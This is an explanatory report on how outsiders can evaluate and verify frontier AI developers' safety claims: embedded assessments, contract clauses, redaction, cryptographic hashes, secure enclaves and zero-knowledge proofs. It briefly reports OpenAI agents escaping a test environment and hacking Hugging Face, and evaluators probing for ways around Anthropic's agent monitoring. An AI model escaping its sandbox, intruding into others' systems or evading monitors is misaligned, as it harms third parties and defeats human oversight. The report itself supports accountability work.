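Some facts, such as whether a company's staff follow its safety procedures, are hard to establish through any interface. In an embedded assessment, outsiders instead get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The first at a leading AI developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. The employee's task was to find ways around part of the company's monitoring of its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

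The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. METR included the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI. Three weeks were enough to cover only some of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account does not mention any check on whether Anthropic's staff responded properly to the monitors' warnings.

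The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between July 7 and 13. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days.

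They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Three people reading eight hours a day for the six days would have had less than half a second per entry. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The 91-page report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved during one week, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety practices in general.

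noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's statement that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. That removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still chose the investigators and the dates. METR's *Updates* page lists a further exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its agents. They too found new weaknesses.

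Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a company's systems change too quickly for occasional visits. If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose times when it expects good results. But members of a permanent team may grow close to the people they are assessing. To counter this, colleagues who work elsewhere can review the team's findings.

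Developers have reasons to be reluctant to host evaluators. Evaluators working in a developer's office overhear things outside their assignment, and what they write may be disclosed in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a bank that a US court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer might prefer that no such report be written, because a customer suing over a broken commitment would want to use it as evidence.

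In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter sets five conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest.
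- Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms they agreed to.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

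A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described arrangements that meet several of these conditions. METR now has employee-like access and will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with other organizations. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that six METR researchers have company laptops and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand.

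Some evidence suggests that METR will contradict its host. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

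Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so whether it satisfies the letter's first condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic's products.

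An embedded team is unlikely to spend its time on the hospital's drug questions. But with little extra work, it could act as the hospital's auditor by looking up the January test in the developer's records and confirming which model file was tested. Few customers could get that access, even with a contractual right to audit.

### What companies do with outside findings

Better access is of limited use if nobody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading AI models. The paper classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety policies.

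Of the findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no public response from the company that was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and that credited the outside finding. The study documents some response from policymakers to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those responses involved binding action.

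The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because the study counts a developer as not responding if it quietly repaired its model or announced a new safeguard without saying who had prompted it. But a customer can't tell these cases from inaction either, so the study still measures what matters to a counterparty. According to its abstract, the pattern arises partly because AI evaluators lack the formal powers of access and follow-up that oversight bodies have in industries such as food and transportation.

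A commitment can make silent repairs visible with little extra work. The developer could promise to publish a list of the findings within 30 days of each outside report, stating for each one that it has fixed the problem, will fix it by a given date, or will not fix it, with the reason. The hospital could then check that every finding had an answer, although it might still need an evaluator to confirm the repairs.

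### Promises to bring in outsiders

Most developers' safety policies mention outside testing. Anthropic's policy, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's uses the same words. OpenAI says it will work with outsiders "when available and feasible". In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

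A developer can hardly break a promise to do what it considers appropriate. If it releases a model without any outside test, it can say that none was appropriate, and no record would prove otherwise. OpenAI's wording is slightly easier to check, since an evaluator could testify that it was available and OpenAI turned it down, but there could still be plenty of dispute over whether the test was "feasible".

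These hedges have a legitimate purpose. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a developer that must wait for one before fixing an urgent security flaw might leave its users exposed. But a promise can allow exceptions and still be possible to break: "Before each new model goes on sale, an outside evaluator tests it for at least 20 business days. If this does not happen, the developer publishes the reason on the day of release." If a new model goes on sale with neither an evaluator's confirmation nor a stated reason, anyone can see that the developer broke its promise.

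The White House accord on "super intelligence" moved some way in this direction. President Trump and six AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Illinois, by contrast, requires yearly outside audits of large developers.

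The September text had no dates. In early December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The right-hand column below shows what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Very little, since a company could rename an existing team |
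| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company has named one |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether an announcement appeared in time |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Nothing, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold it |

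Only the roadmap commitment is easy to mark as kept or broken, and even a vague roadmap would satisfy it. The commitment to hire an auditor sets a date but doesn't define the auditor's task. Stan notes that it also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and never produce a report.

It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. Anthropic described the September accord as a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the December list mentions only an auditor. METR mainly tests systems and assesses risks, which may or may not count as auditing. On a very literal reading, a company that used an unpaid evaluator, as OpenAI did with METR, might not have "hired" anyone.

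A few more words would remove most of these doubts: "By December 31, 2026, the company publishes the name of an outside organization that has agreed to check its compliance with its safety policy, and the agreed scope. That organization publishes its first report by June 30, 2027." Readers can check both commitments by seeing whether the documents were published by those dates.

### Clauses that protect independence

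The hospital may never meet the evaluator, so it has to use the terms of appointment to judge whether the evaluator is independent. It can first check that the fee does not vary with the findings, through a term such as "The developer pays the full fee before testing begins, whatever the result." The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out payments that depend on results, but an evaluator paid a flat fee still has a reason to please the developer if it hopes to be hired again. An evaluator that earns $200,000 a year and expects four more years of work could lose $800,000 if it annoys the developer.

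A fixed term with no immediate reappointment reduces that pressure because the evaluator has no renewal to protect. None of the letter's five conditions requires such a term, although the condition on funding has a similar purpose. The contract could say: "The evaluator serves for three years, and the developer may not reappoint it for the following three." However, the replacement has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and there may not be many candidates. Charnock and colleagues raise the same difficulty about rotating evaluators between assessments.

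A three-year term does little to protect the evaluator if the developer can end it after a bad report. The letter asks for protection against retaliation, and a contract can turn this into a limit on dismissal: "The developer may dismiss the evaluator or cut off its access only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality. It must tell customers within five business days, and an arbitrator decides any dispute." The clause covers access because an evaluator without it cannot do the work. The hospital cannot judge whether a security breach was serious, but it will at least know that the evaluator has been dismissed or has lost access.

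The commitment should give the evaluator editorial control and set a publication deadline: "The evaluator decides what its report concludes and publishes it within 60 days of finishing the tests. The developer may point out factual errors and may ask for redactions only in the categories listed here." Without the deadline, a developer could hold up an unfavorable report by disputing its facts for months. The hospital should also look for an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw before publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss such clauses, which may persuade more companies to take part, but the reports a counterparty reads will then disproportionately be the favorable ones. If the parties keep an exit clause, the evaluator should be free to announce that the developer used it.

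Cooling-off periods address the risk that assessors will favor a developer in the hope of a job. US law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work from a bank they have examined. An equivalent clause might read: "For 12 months after the assessment ends, nobody who worked on it may accept a job or paid work from the developer or its competitors." Including competitors also protects the developer's secrets. Such a ban makes it harder to recruit assessors, because many qualified people have worked for an AI company or expect to, and a longer ban might leave nobody willing to do the assessment.

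A small hospital negotiating on its own will not get all of this. But the developer's other hospital customers need much the same test, and 200 of them paying $2,000 a year each would raise $400,000. If a committee of the hospitals chose the evaluator and paid it from that fund, the developer would not control the appointment or the fee. The developer would still control access to the model, so each hospital's licence would have to require it to give the evaluator access.

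## Disclosing methods and results without giving the test away

An evaluator that the hospitals chose and paid would still have to decide how much to publish. The hospitals need to see the questions and the grading to know whether a pass means anything. But if the developer sees them too, it may train its next model on them, on purpose or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training data of about half of 31 models.

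Even a partial leak can ruin a test. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions it hasn't seen, but has memorized safe answers to half of the test's 3,000 questions. It then has about a 92% chance of passing, compared with 3.5% if none had leaked.

Some material is risky to publish for other reasons. A detailed report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one. Test records can also reveal how a company trains its models. Anthropic said in October that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that material could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

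### From full publication to a private audit

If the evaluator publishes the whole test, any pharmacist can read the questions and judge how good they are. The hospital's questions aren't dangerous, so the main drawback is that models can learn them. This matters much less once the evaluator stops using a question. An evaluator that writes new questions every year could publish the old ones with the model's answers, so the hospital could judge last year's test in full.

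For questions still in use, the evaluator can publish the method and keep the questions hidden. It could print 20 samples and describe how it drew the questions from patients' messages, what share concern children, and how it grades the answers. A pharmacist could then notice that the test leaves out kidney disease, but would have to take the evaluator's word that the other 2,980 questions resemble the samples.

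Questions kept hidden from a developer still reach its servers the first time the test is run. Trask and colleagues point out that even a developer that promises to keep no logs could accidentally include the questions in training. They propose running the test inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read.

The evaluator can also leave a sealed copy of the test with a third party, such as a law firm, before testing begins. The firm opens it only if there is a dispute, and needs no knowledge of medicine or AI. This makes it hard for the evaluator to swap questions after seeing the answers, but one more organisation could leak the questions. The contract has to specify who can demand that the firm open the copy.

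A cryptographic hash serves much the same purpose without giving anyone else the file. The evaluator publishes the hash before the test and discloses the file only if someone disputes the result.

Finally, the evaluator can show everything to an auditor, who publishes a conclusion. Unlike a law firm or a hash, the auditor can judge whether the questions were suitable, but the public may learn very little. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure for embedded assessments: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend the detailed report. If the auditor said only that it had "reviewed the test", the hospital would not know whether the auditor found the test suitable.

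### A hash in the hospital's case

A hash can fix a set of questions, just as it identifies a model file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the one for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two different files with the same hash.

The hospital's evaluator could use it as follows:

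1. On March 1 the evaluator puts the 3,000 questions, the grading guide and the passing score into one file, and adds a long random string of characters.
2. It calculates the hash, sends it to the hospital and the developer, and posts it publicly. It keeps the file to itself.
3. On March 8 it runs the test. The model gives 26 dangerous answers, six more than the limit.
4. The developer complains that the evaluator made the grading guide stricter after reading the answers.
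5. The evaluator gives the March 1 file to an arbitrator, who calculates its hash. If all 64 characters match, the arbitrator can read the guide as it stood a week before the test and compare it with the grades.

The random string prevents guessing. If a developer published the hash of just "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

A matching hash proves that the file existed by March 1 and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the evaluator ran the test or used the right model, or that the developer hadn't already seen the questions. It also doesn't prove that the questions are useful, since a file of 3,000 easy questions about headaches would pass the same check.

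A party can also abuse the method by publishing hashes of ten different files and later producing whichever one suits it. The contract should allow only one numbered hash per test. It should also cover missing files. If the developer ran the test and can't produce a matching file within ten business days, the test could count as failed. If an outside evaluator loses the file, it would be fairer to repeat the test at the evaluator's expense.

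Handing over the whole file exposes every question to everyone in the dispute. To avoid this, the evaluator can hash each question separately, with its own random string, and publish all 3,000 hashes. The arbitrator then picks 50 questions at random to inspect, and the other 2,950 stay hidden. If a tenth of the questions were far too easy, the chance that the sample would miss all of them would be about 0.5%.

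The developer could do the same with its own test logs by sending the hospital a hash on the day of each test. A dishonest developer could still invent a log that day, but it couldn't rewrite the log two years later to fit its defense in a lawsuit.

### What the published report should contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other fields. The table below applies some of its requirements to the hospital's test.

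| Part of the report | Some of what STREAM asks for | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question with the model's response | Wrong doses reaching patients, the limit of 20 failures, and one dose question with its answer |
| Questions and grading | The number and type of questions, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people | 3,000 patient messages, and the share of known dangerous answers that the grader caught |
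| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods for drawing out abilities | The file hash, the filter settings and the hospital's system prompt |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Failures in each run, and a second result with the filters off |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or another comparison | How often pharmacists gave dangerous answers to the same messages |
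| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, any notable disagreements, and the time allowed for interpretation before release | Whether the model is fit for nurses to use, and who on the team disagreed |

The baseline would let the hospital compare the model's mistakes with those of pharmacists, which the passing score alone does not. A 1% rate of dangerous answers is alarming if pharmacists make such mistakes 0.1% of the time, but much less so if they make them 2% of the time.

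Anyone can check a report against the checklist without access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did this with three reports that developers had published that spring, before the checklist existed.

Even experienced evaluators can leave out basic details. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, a reader asked which version METR had tested. Lucas Sato, answering for METR, said it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this. Sato added that the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's document about the model and its safety tests, was clearer about this.

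A system card can also cite a well-known test that the developer has altered. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's card for its o3 model. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published biology test, with open-ended ones. That probably made the test harder and more realistic, but readers couldn't compare o3's score directly with scores on the original.

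If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. The hospital should also want the computing budget and the checks for invalid results, which OpenAI asks for in its newer guidance.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could satisfy every item while describing a poor test in detail. It still gives the hospital a promise that an employee could check in an afternoon: "The report answers every question on the attached checklist or gives the reason for leaving it out."

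### Counting every run

A complete report on one run can mislead if there were nine others. A model that gives dangerous answers to 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of passing the short test, which has 300 prompts and allows no failures. If the developer runs the test ten times with fresh prompts, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

The developer could then publish an entirely true report of the one pass, with the right model version and honest grading.

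Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading developer privately tested 27 variants of its model there and then published the top scorer. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors too high, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance error in a single score. With a standard error of five points, the developer would have gained about ten points by luck.

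Developers have good reasons to test many versions while they build a model, and the hospital doesn't need to see every experiment, so the contract can separate practice runs from runs that count. Before each run that counts, the developer would enter the date, the model's hash and the hash of the question file in a numbered register that the hospital can read. Afterwards it would add the result, even if it stopped the run early. Without that last rule, a developer could stop a run when the failures got close to 20, blame a technical fault and leave out the result.

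A developer that keeps the register alone can still leave out runs. The hospital is better protected if an outside evaluator holds the questions, because the developer then can't run the test in secret. The first run exposes the questions to the developer's servers, so any repeat needs new ones.

The parties can allow retries if they make the passing score stricter to account for them. With 3,000 prompts and 20 failures allowed, a model at the permitted failure rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Allowing only 18 failures lowers that chance to below 4%. A model with half the permitted failure rate would still pass at least once more than 99% of the time, so the stricter score does little harm to an honest developer.

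The report should also include planned checks that never took place. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR planned to verify how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers know that its report does not cover the question.

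### Redaction at Anthropic

The same assessment is the clearest recent case of heavy redaction. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

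Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

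Much of the remaining evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. By METR's main estimate, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader could accept all of this evidence and still suspect that progress had barely sped up. METR had other reasons for its conclusion, but readers can't see them and so can't evaluate them.

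According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to leave out confidential details that might help competitors move faster. This is a serious concern because METR was investigating how fast AI research might speed up, and details of what speeds it up could help competitors do the same. A developer that couldn't protect such details might also refuse to let evaluators in. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

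In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR employee Cotra (2026) argues for publishing more, because outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie but should not have to trust their scientific judgment. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders cannot tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra also notes that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Secrecy that slows competitors may therefore also slow the spread of better safety practices.

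Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a private version can add. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but sounded more certain. METR could point this out because it had read both versions.

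Anthropic's reason for redacting is also a stronger reason not to publish than not to disclose confidentially. In November a committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused in a December 4 letter from its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing the same concern about competitors and accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argues that a good reason not to publish something doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in private. The committee's members aren't Anthropic's competitors, although sharing the report with more people does make a leak more likely.

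### Drafting the right to redact

The hospital's contract can list the permitted grounds for redaction, along with facts that the developer may never remove:

"The developer may redact only test questions still in use, instructions for defeating a safeguard, the training methods listed in the annex, and details that identify a person. It may not redact the model version, the dates, the number of runs, the scores or the evaluator's conclusions."

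A ground for withholding details as broad as "information that could help competitors" would cover almost anything informative. A developer that wants to protect its training methods can list them by type in the annex before anyone knows the test results.

Each redaction should appear in the text as a visible gap labelled with the reason for it. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. In such cases, the evaluator can use a general label, such as "forecasts of future models," as METR did in a table of what it could and could not discuss.

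The evaluator should also have to state whether the redactions matter. METR's statements have varied enough to help readers judge the published evidence. In its report on four companies this spring, METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions. A reader can rely on that report's published evidence much more than on the November assessment's. The contract should require a statement in every report, because an evaluator that volunteers one only when it objects to the redactions may annoy its host. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

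Such a clause could read: "The evaluator reads the unredacted report and states whether any redacted or omitted material was important to its conclusions and, if it can tell, whether that material made the model look safer or more dangerous." The clause needs "if it can tell" because the same evidence can have several plausible interpretations, as METR found at Anthropic.

The word "omitted" covers evidence that the developer never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a February 2026 Anthropic report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, so a clause that mentioned only redactions would not have applied. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave the rest out.

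If the evaluator says that its conclusion depends on missing material, the hospital needs a way to follow up. The contract could let the hospital appoint a pharmacist or statistician who has no ties to a competitor and signs a confidentiality agreement. That person would read the full report at the developer's office and tell the hospital only whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

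## Technical proof that the named model took the named test

A reviewer who reads the full report at the developer's office still depends on the developer's records. If the log gives the hash of the January file but the developer tested some other file, the reviewer cannot tell from the report. The hospital needs evidence that the developer tested the file in the specification, and that the same file now produces the answers its nurses receive.

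Special hardware or a mathematical proof can provide some of this evidence. Where neither is available, someone can compare the answers the nurses get with answers from the tested model.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

A secure enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into a chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so a cloud company that copied that memory from its own machine would get unreadable data.

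Trask and colleagues explain how an outsider can find out what software is inside an enclave. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing control to it, a process called measurement. The chip signs the full set of hashes, and the signed statement is the attestation.

The hashes are useful only to someone who knows what they should be. The software's developers therefore publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that everyone who compiles it gets the same file, bit for bit. An evaluator can then calculate the expected hashes itself or ask someone it trusts to do so. The evaluator checks the chip's signature, compares the hashes, and confirms that the attestation contains a random number it has just sent. Without that number, the enclave's host could pass off an old attestation as a new one.

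The parties have to trust the chipmaker for the chip's lowest-level software because it is secret. But every customer's chip runs the same version, so a cloud company can't prepare a special one to deceive the hospital's evaluator.

### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

The hospital's evaluator wants to hide its questions from the developer, and the developer wants to hide its weights from the evaluator. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, they could share an enclave as follows:

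1. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud company. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each of them requests a fresh attestation and checks it.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The evaluator uploads the 3,000 questions and the grading program in the same way.
4. Each reads the other's code, apart from any passages the other has blacked out. Software in the enclave confirms that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
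5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases only what they agreed on, such as "26 dangerous answers out of 3,000".
6. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

If pharmacists have to check the answers that the grading program flags, the enclave must release those answers to them as well as the total. The attestation also needs to cover the model. A chip that measures only the software will produce the same attestation whichever model file the developer uploads, so the software should hash that file and include the hash in the attestation.

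### The Gemini pilot

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 27, 2026) announced a trial of this procedure on a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as the first evaluator and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as the second. OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that handled the uploads and approvals.

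The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel memory encryption and a single NVIDIA H100, an AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, and used only prompts that no model had processed before. These covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

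According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses, so they saw more than a total score. Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety.

They put the extra computing at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not a measurement in the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's institute, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Neither side had secrets to lose in that trial, but both did in 2026.

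AVERI still had to take much on trust. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's software from open-source parts alone, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because those builds depend on Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker do not work together against them. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud and also owned the model, and the model's owner was not supposed to see the prompts. This does not suggest that Google looked at them, but a hospital that expected a dispute could ask for an enclave on another company's cloud, with an attestation that a third party verifies.

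### Connecting the test to the service

Trask and colleagues do not describe a step that compares the model in the enclave with the one behind Google's public service. To link the tested model to the public one, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the auditor and the developer run the test in an enclave and put the attested result in a public registry, which users can check.

In the hospital's case, the developer would also serve the model from enclaves. When a nurse opens the program, the hospital's software requests an attestation, reads the hash of the model file and looks it up in the registry. If the registry shows a pass for that hash, the nurse can use the program. If the developer had replaced the model overnight, the software would detect the change before the nurse asked a question.

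*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. Even a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 processors like the one in the Gemini pilot, all exchanging encrypted data. The summary also warns that enclaves offer limited protection against physical attacks on the chip.

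### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier relies on mathematics instead of trusting a chipmaker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short string that ties it to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then produces a proof that the committed weights generate that answer from the question. Anyone can check the proof using only the commitment, the question and the answer, without learning anything else about the weights.

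The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because the developer's software rewrites the calculation as polynomials. If a step is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a comparison at one of *N* points, chosen at random, misses the difference with probability

$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{d}{N}$$

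In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system that draws most of these points from about 2<sup>124</sup> possibilities. The software derives each point from a hash of its earlier work, which stops a dishonest developer from choosing a convenient one.

Tobin South and colleagues applied the idea to test results in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their method uses zkSNARKs, a type of short zero-knowledge proof, to let a developer publish a score on a public set of questions with proof that a model with fixed, secret weights earned it. They demonstrated it on models far smaller than today's leading language models, and the computation needed to produce the proofs has been the main obstacle ever since.

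That overhead has fallen quickly. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. The other figures in the table come from Solberg.

| System | Largest model | Time to produce proofs | Hides the weights |
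|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per answer | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |

At these speeds a developer could afford to prove a whole test. Suppose the hospital's model were the size of Sable's, and each question and answer filled 4,096 tokens, far longer than most patients' messages. Proving all 3,000 answers would take one graphics processor about 77 hours and cost about $192 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per answer. The proofs would fill more than 400 gigabytes.

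Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A developer with a secret model would reach that number during its seventh test. FlashProve does not have this problem, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Even with this setting, FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short. For example, the proof would still be valid if the model wrote "Take two tablets, unless you have kidney disease" and the nurse saw only the first three words.

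Both systems also prove answers from a slightly different model than the one ordinarily used. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and tiny rounding differences can change the next word, so the proof systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. On a standard text, Sable's converted model and the original disagreed about the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions, and the converted model scored 1.4 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test. For the hospital, the remedy is to test the converted model and serve that same version to the nurses. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving answers from a model as companies normally serve it, but the main result, which took about seven and a half minutes, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

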